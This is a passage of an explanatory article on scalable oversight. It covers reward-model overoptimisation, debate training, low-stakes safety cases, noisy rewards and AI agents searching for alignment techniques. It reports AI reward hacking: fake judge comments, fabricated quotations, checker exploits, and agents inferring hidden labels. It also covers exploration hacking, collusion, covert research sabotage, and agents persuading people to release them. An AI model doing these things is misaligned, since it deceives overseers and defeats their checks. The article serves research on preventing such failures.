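Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied the idea to a policy's own answers in 2026. For about $500, it generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that a judge liked best raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. When a critic was added, selection raised accuracy instead. On logic puzzles, selecting with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference, though with only 28 questions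 the group could easily have missed a small effect.

If a judge's approval and true accuracy already diverge when the judge chooses among ten answers, training against that judge will probably go badly. Passing this best-of-n test is weaker evidence that training will go well, because the test treats each question separately. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn a trick on one question and then use it on all the others.

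### How quality changes as the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human verdicts was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the larger model's verdicts, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

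Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the improvement in gold score. The results fitted these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. (The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy is no better than when it started. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who watches only the proxy's score gets no warning of the peak.

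For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. They also found that:

- Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies did little better than chance.
- A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.
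- The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

Ordinary random error can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, some answers would get high proxy scores only because their noise was positive. Selecting for high proxy scores would then raise the gold score more slowly than the proxy's score, but would still raise it. A fall suggests that the policy has learned to produce answers that the proxy consistently overrates, like the 1% in the example.

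Later work extended the curves to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, so leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

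The 2022 paper had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

The argument treats training as choosing from a set of answers whose quality is normally distributed. The best of n such answers lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't support a better choice than the best of 2M answers. Limiting KL divergence to K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers. The smaller of 2M and e^K therefore limits how much training can improve quality.

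Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under the formula, a tenfold increase to 3 million comparisons would raise the limit by only about 9%. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M. A larger K risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one misses some of the possible improvement.

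### Training on debate verdicts

The models in the debate results above had not been trained to win debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate copies of itself, again on hidden stories. Each speech was rewarded according to the judge's expected confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate, and training used no answer key. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a lone consultant to be more persuasive produced no such gain.

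During training, the debaters came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant mostly repeated itself. The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little, since judges were right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where they read arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's.

The debaters in that experiment defended assigned answers, so it couldn't show whether debate improves a policy's own answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics. One model both wrote solutions and criticised them. A weaker model, which stayed unchanged, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to monitor training.

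When the solver was trained without a critic, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the rewards, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the last two figures. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the two extra percentage points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

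The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. A round of rebuttal restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

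In preliminary runs, a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, however, had found that an untrained critic was enough. The most likely reason for the difference is that choosing among ten or twenty answers puts much less pressure on a critic than a full training run does. The 2026 study's task was easier than those scalable oversight is meant for, since its judge and policy were similar models and every problem had a definite answer.

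### Fresh answers and fresh expert judgements

A developer working on a hard-to-judge task has no gold score to plot and no answer key to consult. What they can usually afford is a small number of careful expert judgements, and these are most useful when they concern the answers the policy is giving now. Answers collected before training may not contain any of the tricks that the policy has learned since. The procedure is:

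1. Pause training at regular intervals and draw a random sample of answers from the current policy.
2. Have experts grade them without seeing the reward model's scores.
3. Compare both sets of scores with those from the last check.
4. If the reward has risen and the experts' scores have fallen, stop and go back to the earlier copy of the policy.
5. Use expert judgements of recent answers to update the reward model, then carry on.

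A larger sample is more likely to include a rare trick, though the experts still have to recognise it. If 1% of answers contain a trick, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If the trick earns high rewards, it will spread, and once it appears in 10% of answers, even a sample of 30 will probably include it.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested procedures of this kind on two tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for an alignment research proposal. The second task is close to the one for which Leike wanted a training signal. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, and a copy of the model in training served as the reward model.

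For comparison, the researchers also trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. They use "performance gap recovered" (PGR) to mean the share of this improvement achieved by methods that need fewer expert judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Gap recovered | Reduction in expert judgements |
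|---|---|---|
| Stories: weak model, never updated | 8% | – |
| Stories: weak model with updated rubrics | up to 35% | about 50 times |
| Stories: weak model retrained on less feedback | about 80% | up to 20 times |
| Stories: weak model retrained on more feedback | 100% | 3 times |
| Research plans: weak model, never updated | 39% | – |
| Research plans: weak model with updated rubrics | about 35% | about 30 times |
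| Research plans: weak model retrained on feedback | 100% | 10 times |

In the rubric runs, the expert graded 100 fresh answers after every 50 training steps. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, Ye and Benton rewrote the rubric using new feedback. Otherwise, training continued. They checked this often because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. They used most of the expert judgements for these checks and for choosing between rubrics. Rewrites after the first helped little, and on research plans the method did no better than a weak judge with its original instructions.

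Retraining the reward model worked much better. The research-plan run that used the least feedback began with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 after every 250 steps. These reward models were robust enough that Ye and Benton could update them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

Reward models trained only on the expert's written reasons did as well as those also trained on the scores, while those trained only on the scores were over-optimised within 200 steps after every update. If this holds for human experts, developers should ask them to explain a few judgements rather than score many answers.

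A developer could also track how closely the reward model's scores correlate with expert scores. In this study, the correlation fell as training went on, and fell faster for reward models that were easier to exploit. The correlation isn't a reliable guide by itself, because expert scores sometimes dropped even while it was positive. Measuring it accurately took around 1,000 judgements.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They used an AI model as the expert and treated its opinion as the truth, so the savings may be different with human experts, who disagree with one another and make mistakes. If all the experts like the same kind of bad research plan, checks like these will never reveal it.

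Checks on fresh answers can show that a scoring rule tends to give higher scores to the better answers the policy currently produces. That evidence goes out of date as training changes the policy, and it doesn't show whether any particular answer is good. If experts reject 3 of the 100 high-scoring answers they sample, about 3 of the next 100 high-scoring answers are probably bad too, but nobody knows which. This is acceptable in training as long as a few bad answers can't do serious harm, but anyone who wants to act on a particular answer still has to check it.

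## How many wrong rewards or wrong results can be tolerated

A developer can tolerate bad answers if there is time to correct them before they add up to serious harm. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate and amplification papers, called such settings low-stakes. In a low-stakes setting, no small group of decisions matters much, so only the average over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new judgements and retrain the system.

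### Correcting mistakes after they happen

In online training, the developer keeps collecting judgements of a model's outputs and training the model on them while it is in use. Suppose a model answers customers' questions for a shop, and the shop starts selling a new kind of product. The model's first answers about the product are poor, so judges mark them down, the developer trains the model on those verdicts, and the answers improve. Nobody had to foresee the new product or check each answer before a customer read it.

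Developers normally have to worry that a model will behave well on its training questions but badly on different ones. Under online training, the different questions soon become training questions, and in a low-stakes setting the bad answers in the meantime do little harm. The developer's main remaining task is to give rewards that are right on average for the answers the model actually produces, rather than in every possible situation.

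Let h be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can train on the results, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano wants the system's total loss, compared with a well-aligned system's, to stay below a constant times h·k·√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. If h is 1, k is 100 and the constant is 1, the bound allows an average loss of 0.1 per decision over a million decisions, and 0.01 over 100 million. Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expected something similar to hold for them in practice.

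The bound also assumes perfect rewards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds a term, h·e·T, where e is the share of decisions the system still gets wrong after training. This term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never falls below h·e, however long training continues. If e is 1%, that floor is 0.01 per decision. Online training corrects the mistakes that the judge recognises but keeps rewarding the rest.

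A low-stakes setting can therefore still end badly. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can get worse through steps that each look harmless.

### When 1,000 wrong verdicts cancel out

If 1% of 100,000 verdicts are wrong, training includes 1,000 mistakes. The other 99,000 can outweigh them if the mistakes are random, meaning the judge is equally likely to misjudge any right answer, and equally likely to misjudge any wrong one.

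Let a be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a, so the gap between them is J = 1 − a − b. Common training algorithms depend on this gap because they compare several answers to the same question. If a and b are both 1%, J is 0.98 and training hardly slows down. If they are both 40%, J is 0.2 and the rewards still favor right answers on average. If they are both 50%, J is 0 and the model can't learn anything from the rewards. Above 50%, J is negative and the model learns to give wrong answers.

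*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

Tolerance also varied in other experiments. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that some models did worse on new questions once half or more of the training questions had wrong labels. One model's training reward rose in much the same way however many labels were wrong, probably because it was memorising them, so the problem didn't show in its reward curve.

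Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) think that earlier studies overstated how well training tolerates wrong labels. In one widely cited experiment, at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. With those removed, accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also corrected 62% of a sample of human-written database queries, and found that training on the uncorrected sample lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

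Errors that a model can learn to cause are much more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that was correct except for one deliberate fault. In some runs, it accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi give these results:

| Fault in the checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
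| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning and then stopped improving, because it already earned full reward. When it was "python", the model wrote text that looked like code and made up the output. Few answers contained the word at first, so the checker's initial error rate was very low.

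Rejecting right answers did less damage than accepting wrong ones. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and then caught up. Reducing the checker's errors didn't always help. When it accepted near misses equally on both sides of the right answer, performance leveled off, but an asymmetric version with strictly fewer errors could make performance collapse.

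Judges can have faults like these without anyone planting them. In another study in the survey, an AI judge tended to approve answers that began as if they were about to reason through the problem. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

No single percentage of wrong rewards is safe in every case. A developer who finds ten wrong verdicts in a sample of 1,000 will learn more from reading those ten than from the error rate. If the ten verdicts share a phrase, format or style of argument that the model can reliably produce, training will probably make that kind of error more frequent.

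### When there is nothing to average over

Now suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model, and there is a 1% chance that its decision is wrong. Because it makes the decision only once, it would have no correct decisions to outweigh a wrong one.

The total risk grows as decisions of this kind are repeated. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most guarantees for learning algorithms assume every mistake is recoverable. If some mistakes are irreparable, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each decision. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of getting through 100 decisions safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To keep the total risk low, the risk of each decision has to fall quickly. For example, if it starts at 1% and halves every time, the total never exceeds 2%.

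Plaut and colleagues studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the learner can become nearly as safe as the mentor while still asking less and less often. This suggests referring unfamiliar high-stakes decisions to an expert who knows what is safe, but there may be no such expert when the decision concerns a model more capable than any before it.

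Waiting to see what happens is also an unsafe way to check a release decision. Griffin (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Later research exposes mistakes in most fields, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

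### The cost of finding out late

Even when a mistake can be corrected, the harm depends on how long it takes to find. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them are mistakes that cost $100 each. The total cost is $1,000 if someone finds the problem after one day and $30,000 if it takes 30 days.

Training can make bad decisions accumulate faster than they would at a constant rate. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them are bad on the first day, it will make 70 bad decisions in the first week if that share stays the same. If the judge rewards the bad decisions and their share doubles every day, it will make 1,270. Retraining more often helps only if the judge can detect the mistake. If it can't, the mistake continues until someone finds it another way, and frequent retraining may spread it faster.

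With a research output, people may also build on the mistake. If a developer uses a faulty technique on three models before anyone notices, all three may need retraining.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages research, for example by reporting false results. The arrangement is as follows:

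1. Developers send a technical question to a datacentre with no outside connection. Answering it would take a person about 5 to 15 days, not counting the time to run experiments.
2. The agent works on the question for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and can use the datacentre's computers however it likes.
3. Debates assess the agent's actions, for example by asking whether each one is the right next step. The agent is retrained on the verdicts every k steps.
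4. The agent sends out something like a research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.
5. The developers reset the datacentre.

The debates about actions produce a training signal, so a wrong step can be corrected after it happens. The debates about the paper have to stop a false research output before anyone uses it. If each of five debates had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, all five would miss it once in 100,000 times. But the same checker takes part in every debate, so a claim that gets through one may well get through all five.

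The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest, which here means that it gives correct answers.
3. The agent stays mostly honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Being good at debate means that neither debater could win much more by playing differently. Developers would need a proof that realistic models can play this well, and evidence that training has made them do so. It isn't enough for the reward to level off, because this also happens if both debaters always avoid mentioning a certain kind of flaw, and training can then never reward them for pointing it out. Deliberately avoiding some strategies during training to influence its result is called exploration hacking.

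Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. Marie Buhl, replying to comments as Marie_DB, explained that this would also be evidence against collusion, because a debater that keeps quiet about a flaw could earn more by pointing it out. One possible test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't hiding a weakness. Other ideas include training a model to predict the gains from further exploration and examining the debaters' internal workings.

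None of these methods gives a reliable guarantee yet, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning can do so. In those experiments, however, monitors could detect the resistance and training on good examples could undo it.

A commenter on the version that UK AISI posted on a forum argued that exploration guarantees contain most of the difficulty of alignment. Suppose an AI system knows a password that people could check but would never guess. Trial and error won't uncover it, so a complete guarantee would have to ensure that the system reveals anything it knows that people can verify. A weaker guarantee may be enough for less capable systems, but someone would have to show which strategies it covers.

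Developers could show that debate produces honest answers by proving that it gives nearly the same answers as a much longer process, in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument, and by showing that this longer process reaches the truth. They could test the judges on questions with known answers, and check that the model trained to imitate the judges does so accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out in training, so they worry mainly about systematic errors, but they don't know how low the rate of those must be. They also mention that a debater could use one term in different senses in different parts of an argument, which a judge who sees only one part might not notice.

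The claim that the agent stays honest in use depends on online training, which also addresses the danger that the agent behaves well only during training. Developers would have to show that they retrain often enough and update every copy. This evidence is easier to get than evidence for the other claims, but it supports the claim only while a few errors can't do serious harm.

### Can the setting tolerate the errors?

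Buhl and colleagues suppose that it takes at least Z bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. They don't know which errors the debates will miss, so they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. Developers would then have to show that the agent is unlikely to make Z errors before the next reset.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions per run, with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each, makes one error per run on average.

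| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance of that many in one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | about 0.4% |
| 10 | about one in nine million |

The same error rate can be almost harmless or unacceptable, depending on Z. The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 99 runs and ten coordinated ones in the hundredth. Its average error rate is 0.01%, well below the limit, but the hundredth run reaches Z = 10. A limit on the average error rate therefore doesn't rule out sabotage by an agent that chooses when to make errors. Developers would also need a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that the agent can't coordinate them.

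For an ordinary experiment, Z may well be large. If a bug makes one result wrong, the developers can repeat the experiment with 12 hours of computing, and a later result may contradict the first. But suppose a paper wrongly reports that a new technique stops a model from deceiving people, and the company releases the model mainly because of that finding. Sabotaging the paper may have taken many bad actions, but one false conclusion is enough to cause the wrong decision. The developers still have the paper after the datacentre is reset. If the company has published the model's parameters, it can't get them back. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off but can't undo what the model has already done.

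The setting is therefore low-stakes only if the developers also limit what they do with the results. Buhl and colleagues rely on the repeated debates to stop a false paper. Their argument depends on the checker being right about that particular paper, which an average error rate can't show.

Small problems can also build up across several papers. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk by Pfau (2025), describes a model whose answers all look reasonable but systematically steer researchers away from a useful line of work. Checking each answer for errors wouldn't reveal this. Pfau mentions the idea of training the model so that its choice among equally good answers looks random to a range of tests, which would leave it less room to pursue a hidden aim.

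Commenters on the forum version criticized the setting. One expected the debaters, the simulated judge or all of them together to persuade people to let them out of the restricted environment. This commenter also doubted that there would be a useful period when AI is capable enough to help but not yet vastly more capable than people. Another pointed out that the most important questions may be about actions such as deploying the next version of the system. Answering them would require predicting how the whole world responds, and it is hard to see how a debate could prove such a prediction.

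Buhl agreed that the low-stakes claim "is the weakest part" of the sketch. She wrote that the paper should have emphasized more that the restrictions might not hold, because the agent could persuade someone or interfere with its own online training. The team had treated the claim as a stop-gap because it ultimately wants an argument for high-stakes settings. But she was more optimistic than the commenter that other controls could keep the restrictions in place for a while, with debate catching subtler sabotage.

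### Ideas for high-stakes settings

Before acting, the agent could propose many possible actions, and debates would help to choose among them. Buhl and colleagues think this might keep errors low without relying on later correction, but wouldn't fully solve the problem that a few errors can do serious harm. It could also make things worse if the judge has a weakness, because more proposals mean more chances to exploit it, as in best-of-n sampling.

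They also suggest searching for situations in which the model would behave badly, which methods for detecting exploration hacking might help to find. Developers could then use these situations in training before similar ones came up in use. This would address the loss of online training, although the search could miss some situations.

Buhl and colleagues also hope that people make fewer mistakes about the things that matter most. The errors left after training would then be mostly unimportant, and a low average error rate would be good evidence that the system is safe. They call this plausible but offer no evidence for it. Developers could test it by counting the errors that judges miss and grading each by how much harm it would do.

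## Checking a new training technique found by AI agents

People can check a training technique, even one they don't find plausible, by training a model with it and measuring how that model behaves compared with one trained another way. But the result is only as good as the measurement. AI agents can try hundreds of techniques against the same measurement, which gives them many chances to find one that scores well for the wrong reasons.

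In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents searched for new training techniques. In the April study, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's help. In the August study, they looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour.

### Performance gap recovered

The April problem, weak-to-strong supervision, imitates people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. A small model plays the part of the people. It labels training data, making mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from it. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), along with performance gap recovered (PGR), the measure that Ye and Benton later used. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, it needs three measurements here:

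- weak: the performance of the small model, trained on correct answers
- ceiling: the performance of the large model, trained on correct answers
- student: the performance of the large model, trained with only the small model's help

The formula is PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, and the student is right 75% of the time. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With a gap of 20 points, each point of the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so small measurement errors matter. Computing a PGR requires correct answers, so researchers can only develop techniques this way on tasks that people can already mark.

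Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. Each agent had its own workspace but shared its findings and code with the others. The agents sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

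Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, where the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was right. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained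 guesses, which were much poorer for code.

These transfer scores are better evidence than the 0.97, which did not come from a held-out test. A held-out test is hidden from the developer and is not used to build or tune the method. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were tuning their methods against the test.

### High scores from shortcuts

The agents also found ways to raise the score without learning from a weak teacher. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and used that answer in place of the teacher's label. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, since some groups contained more correct solutions. Other agents inferred hidden labels from changes in the score, or trained many copies of a model with different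 random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of research. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

The study's out-of-distribution tests, whose questions differed from the training questions, missed the shortcuts on mathematics and coding. The coding test used harder problems from the same collection, and the mathematics test used problems from a different competition, but both kept the regularities that the agents had exploited. If the most common answer is usually right in both the training and test sets, a method that picks it will do well on both. A useful test has to change whatever might make a shortcut work, including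 how the answers were collected as well as what the questions are about. Since nobody knows all the shortcuts in advance, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend searching for techniques on several datasets and then testing them on entirely new ones.

### Hiding a benchmark and freezing the write-up

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built many more safeguards into the August study. They took one kind of misbehaviour at a time and had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated this loop:

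1. Read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper.
3. Submit the code to a monitor for approval.
4. Train a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program, which scores it and updates the leaderboard.

The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. For each benchmark, the program calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that brings no improvement on even one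 benchmark gets a total of zero, so a method can't win by doing very well on a single benchmark.

Chen and colleagues kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents. It had to test the same mechanism on different material, because a fix for one mechanism may not help with another. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction involve different mechanisms. The operating system stopped the agents from reading the hidden data, and they never learned which benchmark it was.

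The short paper in step 2 gave the reasoning, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The system froze it before training so that an agent couldn't make up a new explanation after seeing the score. One monitor then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training answers from a stronger model, including the agent itself. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the experiment. Any edit to the code required new approval.

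After the search, the researchers tested the selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and audited them with Petri, an open-source testing tool. In these audits, a Claude model invents a situation designed to provoke the misbehaviour, talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and scores the worst behaviour it sees on a scale of 1 to 10. The audits share no questions or format with the benchmarks. But they are not fully independent of the search, because Claude models carried out both and may overlook the same things.

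Chen and colleagues audited the leading method that scored best on the hidden benchmark. Because they had chosen the method by that score, the score was no longer an unbiased measure of it, and they treat the audits as the real test. For their claim about the hidden benchmark itself, they used the method at the top of the leaderboard, which they had identified without looking at the hidden scores.

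### What the agents achieved

The figures that Chen and colleagues published with the August study show how much of the gap the best method closed on the benchmarks the agents were working on:

| Misbehaviour | Methods tried | Gap closed | What was different about the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
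| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | Model acts as an agent with tools |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | New kind of attack, new grading |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | New format and occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | A regulation left out of the search |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Unseen games from the same collection |
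| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% | New dataset, repeated pushback |

For all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods kept their gains on the larger models and scored better than the untrained model in almost every audit. The audits matter more for power seeking and privacy, because the hidden questions for those two came from a collection that the agents were also working on, so a shortcut of the kind found in April could have carried over.

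The small model would state a fact correctly and then contradict it if the user applied pressure or planted a false claim. The agents' winning method against deception trained the model to give the same answer that it gave without pressure. A model trained only on false claims might learn to contradict everything, so the training data also included matching examples in which the planted claim was true. The best human proposal used the same central idea.

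That proposal came from a comparison between the agents and 28 safety researchers. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years of experience in the field and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, which saw a score after each attempt and could improve their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it did. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 82% with an average of 20% for six human ideas, but the 82% is the best of 163 attempts. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The result supports using agents to produce candidates cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared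 with $150 for a researcher, but it doesn't show that agents have better ideas than people who can run experiments.

Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential. In the appendices, Chen and colleagues report a separate experiment in which agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero.

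### The best of 150 looks better than it is

A search can produce an inflated score even if no agent cheats and no benchmark contains a shortcut. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each gets a score with some random error. The method with the highest score will be one whose error happened to be large and positive. On average, the best of 150 scores about 2.6 standard errors above its true quality, where a standard error is the typical size of the random error. (The approximation √(2 log n) gives 3.2 here, because it runs high unless n is very large.)

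Suppose each method's true accuracy is 60% and a benchmark has 200 questions. The standard error of each method's measured accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

| Equally good methods tried | Average score of the winner | Average score when retested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 150 | 69% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 60% |

The retest has to use new questions. Its random errors then had no effect on which method was selected, so they cancel out on average. A larger benchmark also reduces the overestimate. With 20,000 questions, the best of 150 methods would look less than one point better than it is.

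In practice, some methods are better than others. If the real differences vary as much as the random errors, about half of the winner's lead over the average method is real. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. When every method answers the same questions, the methods share some of the error. The shared part can't help any one method win, so selecting the highest scorer inflates its score less. But rerunning the winner on those questions won't reveal the shared error.

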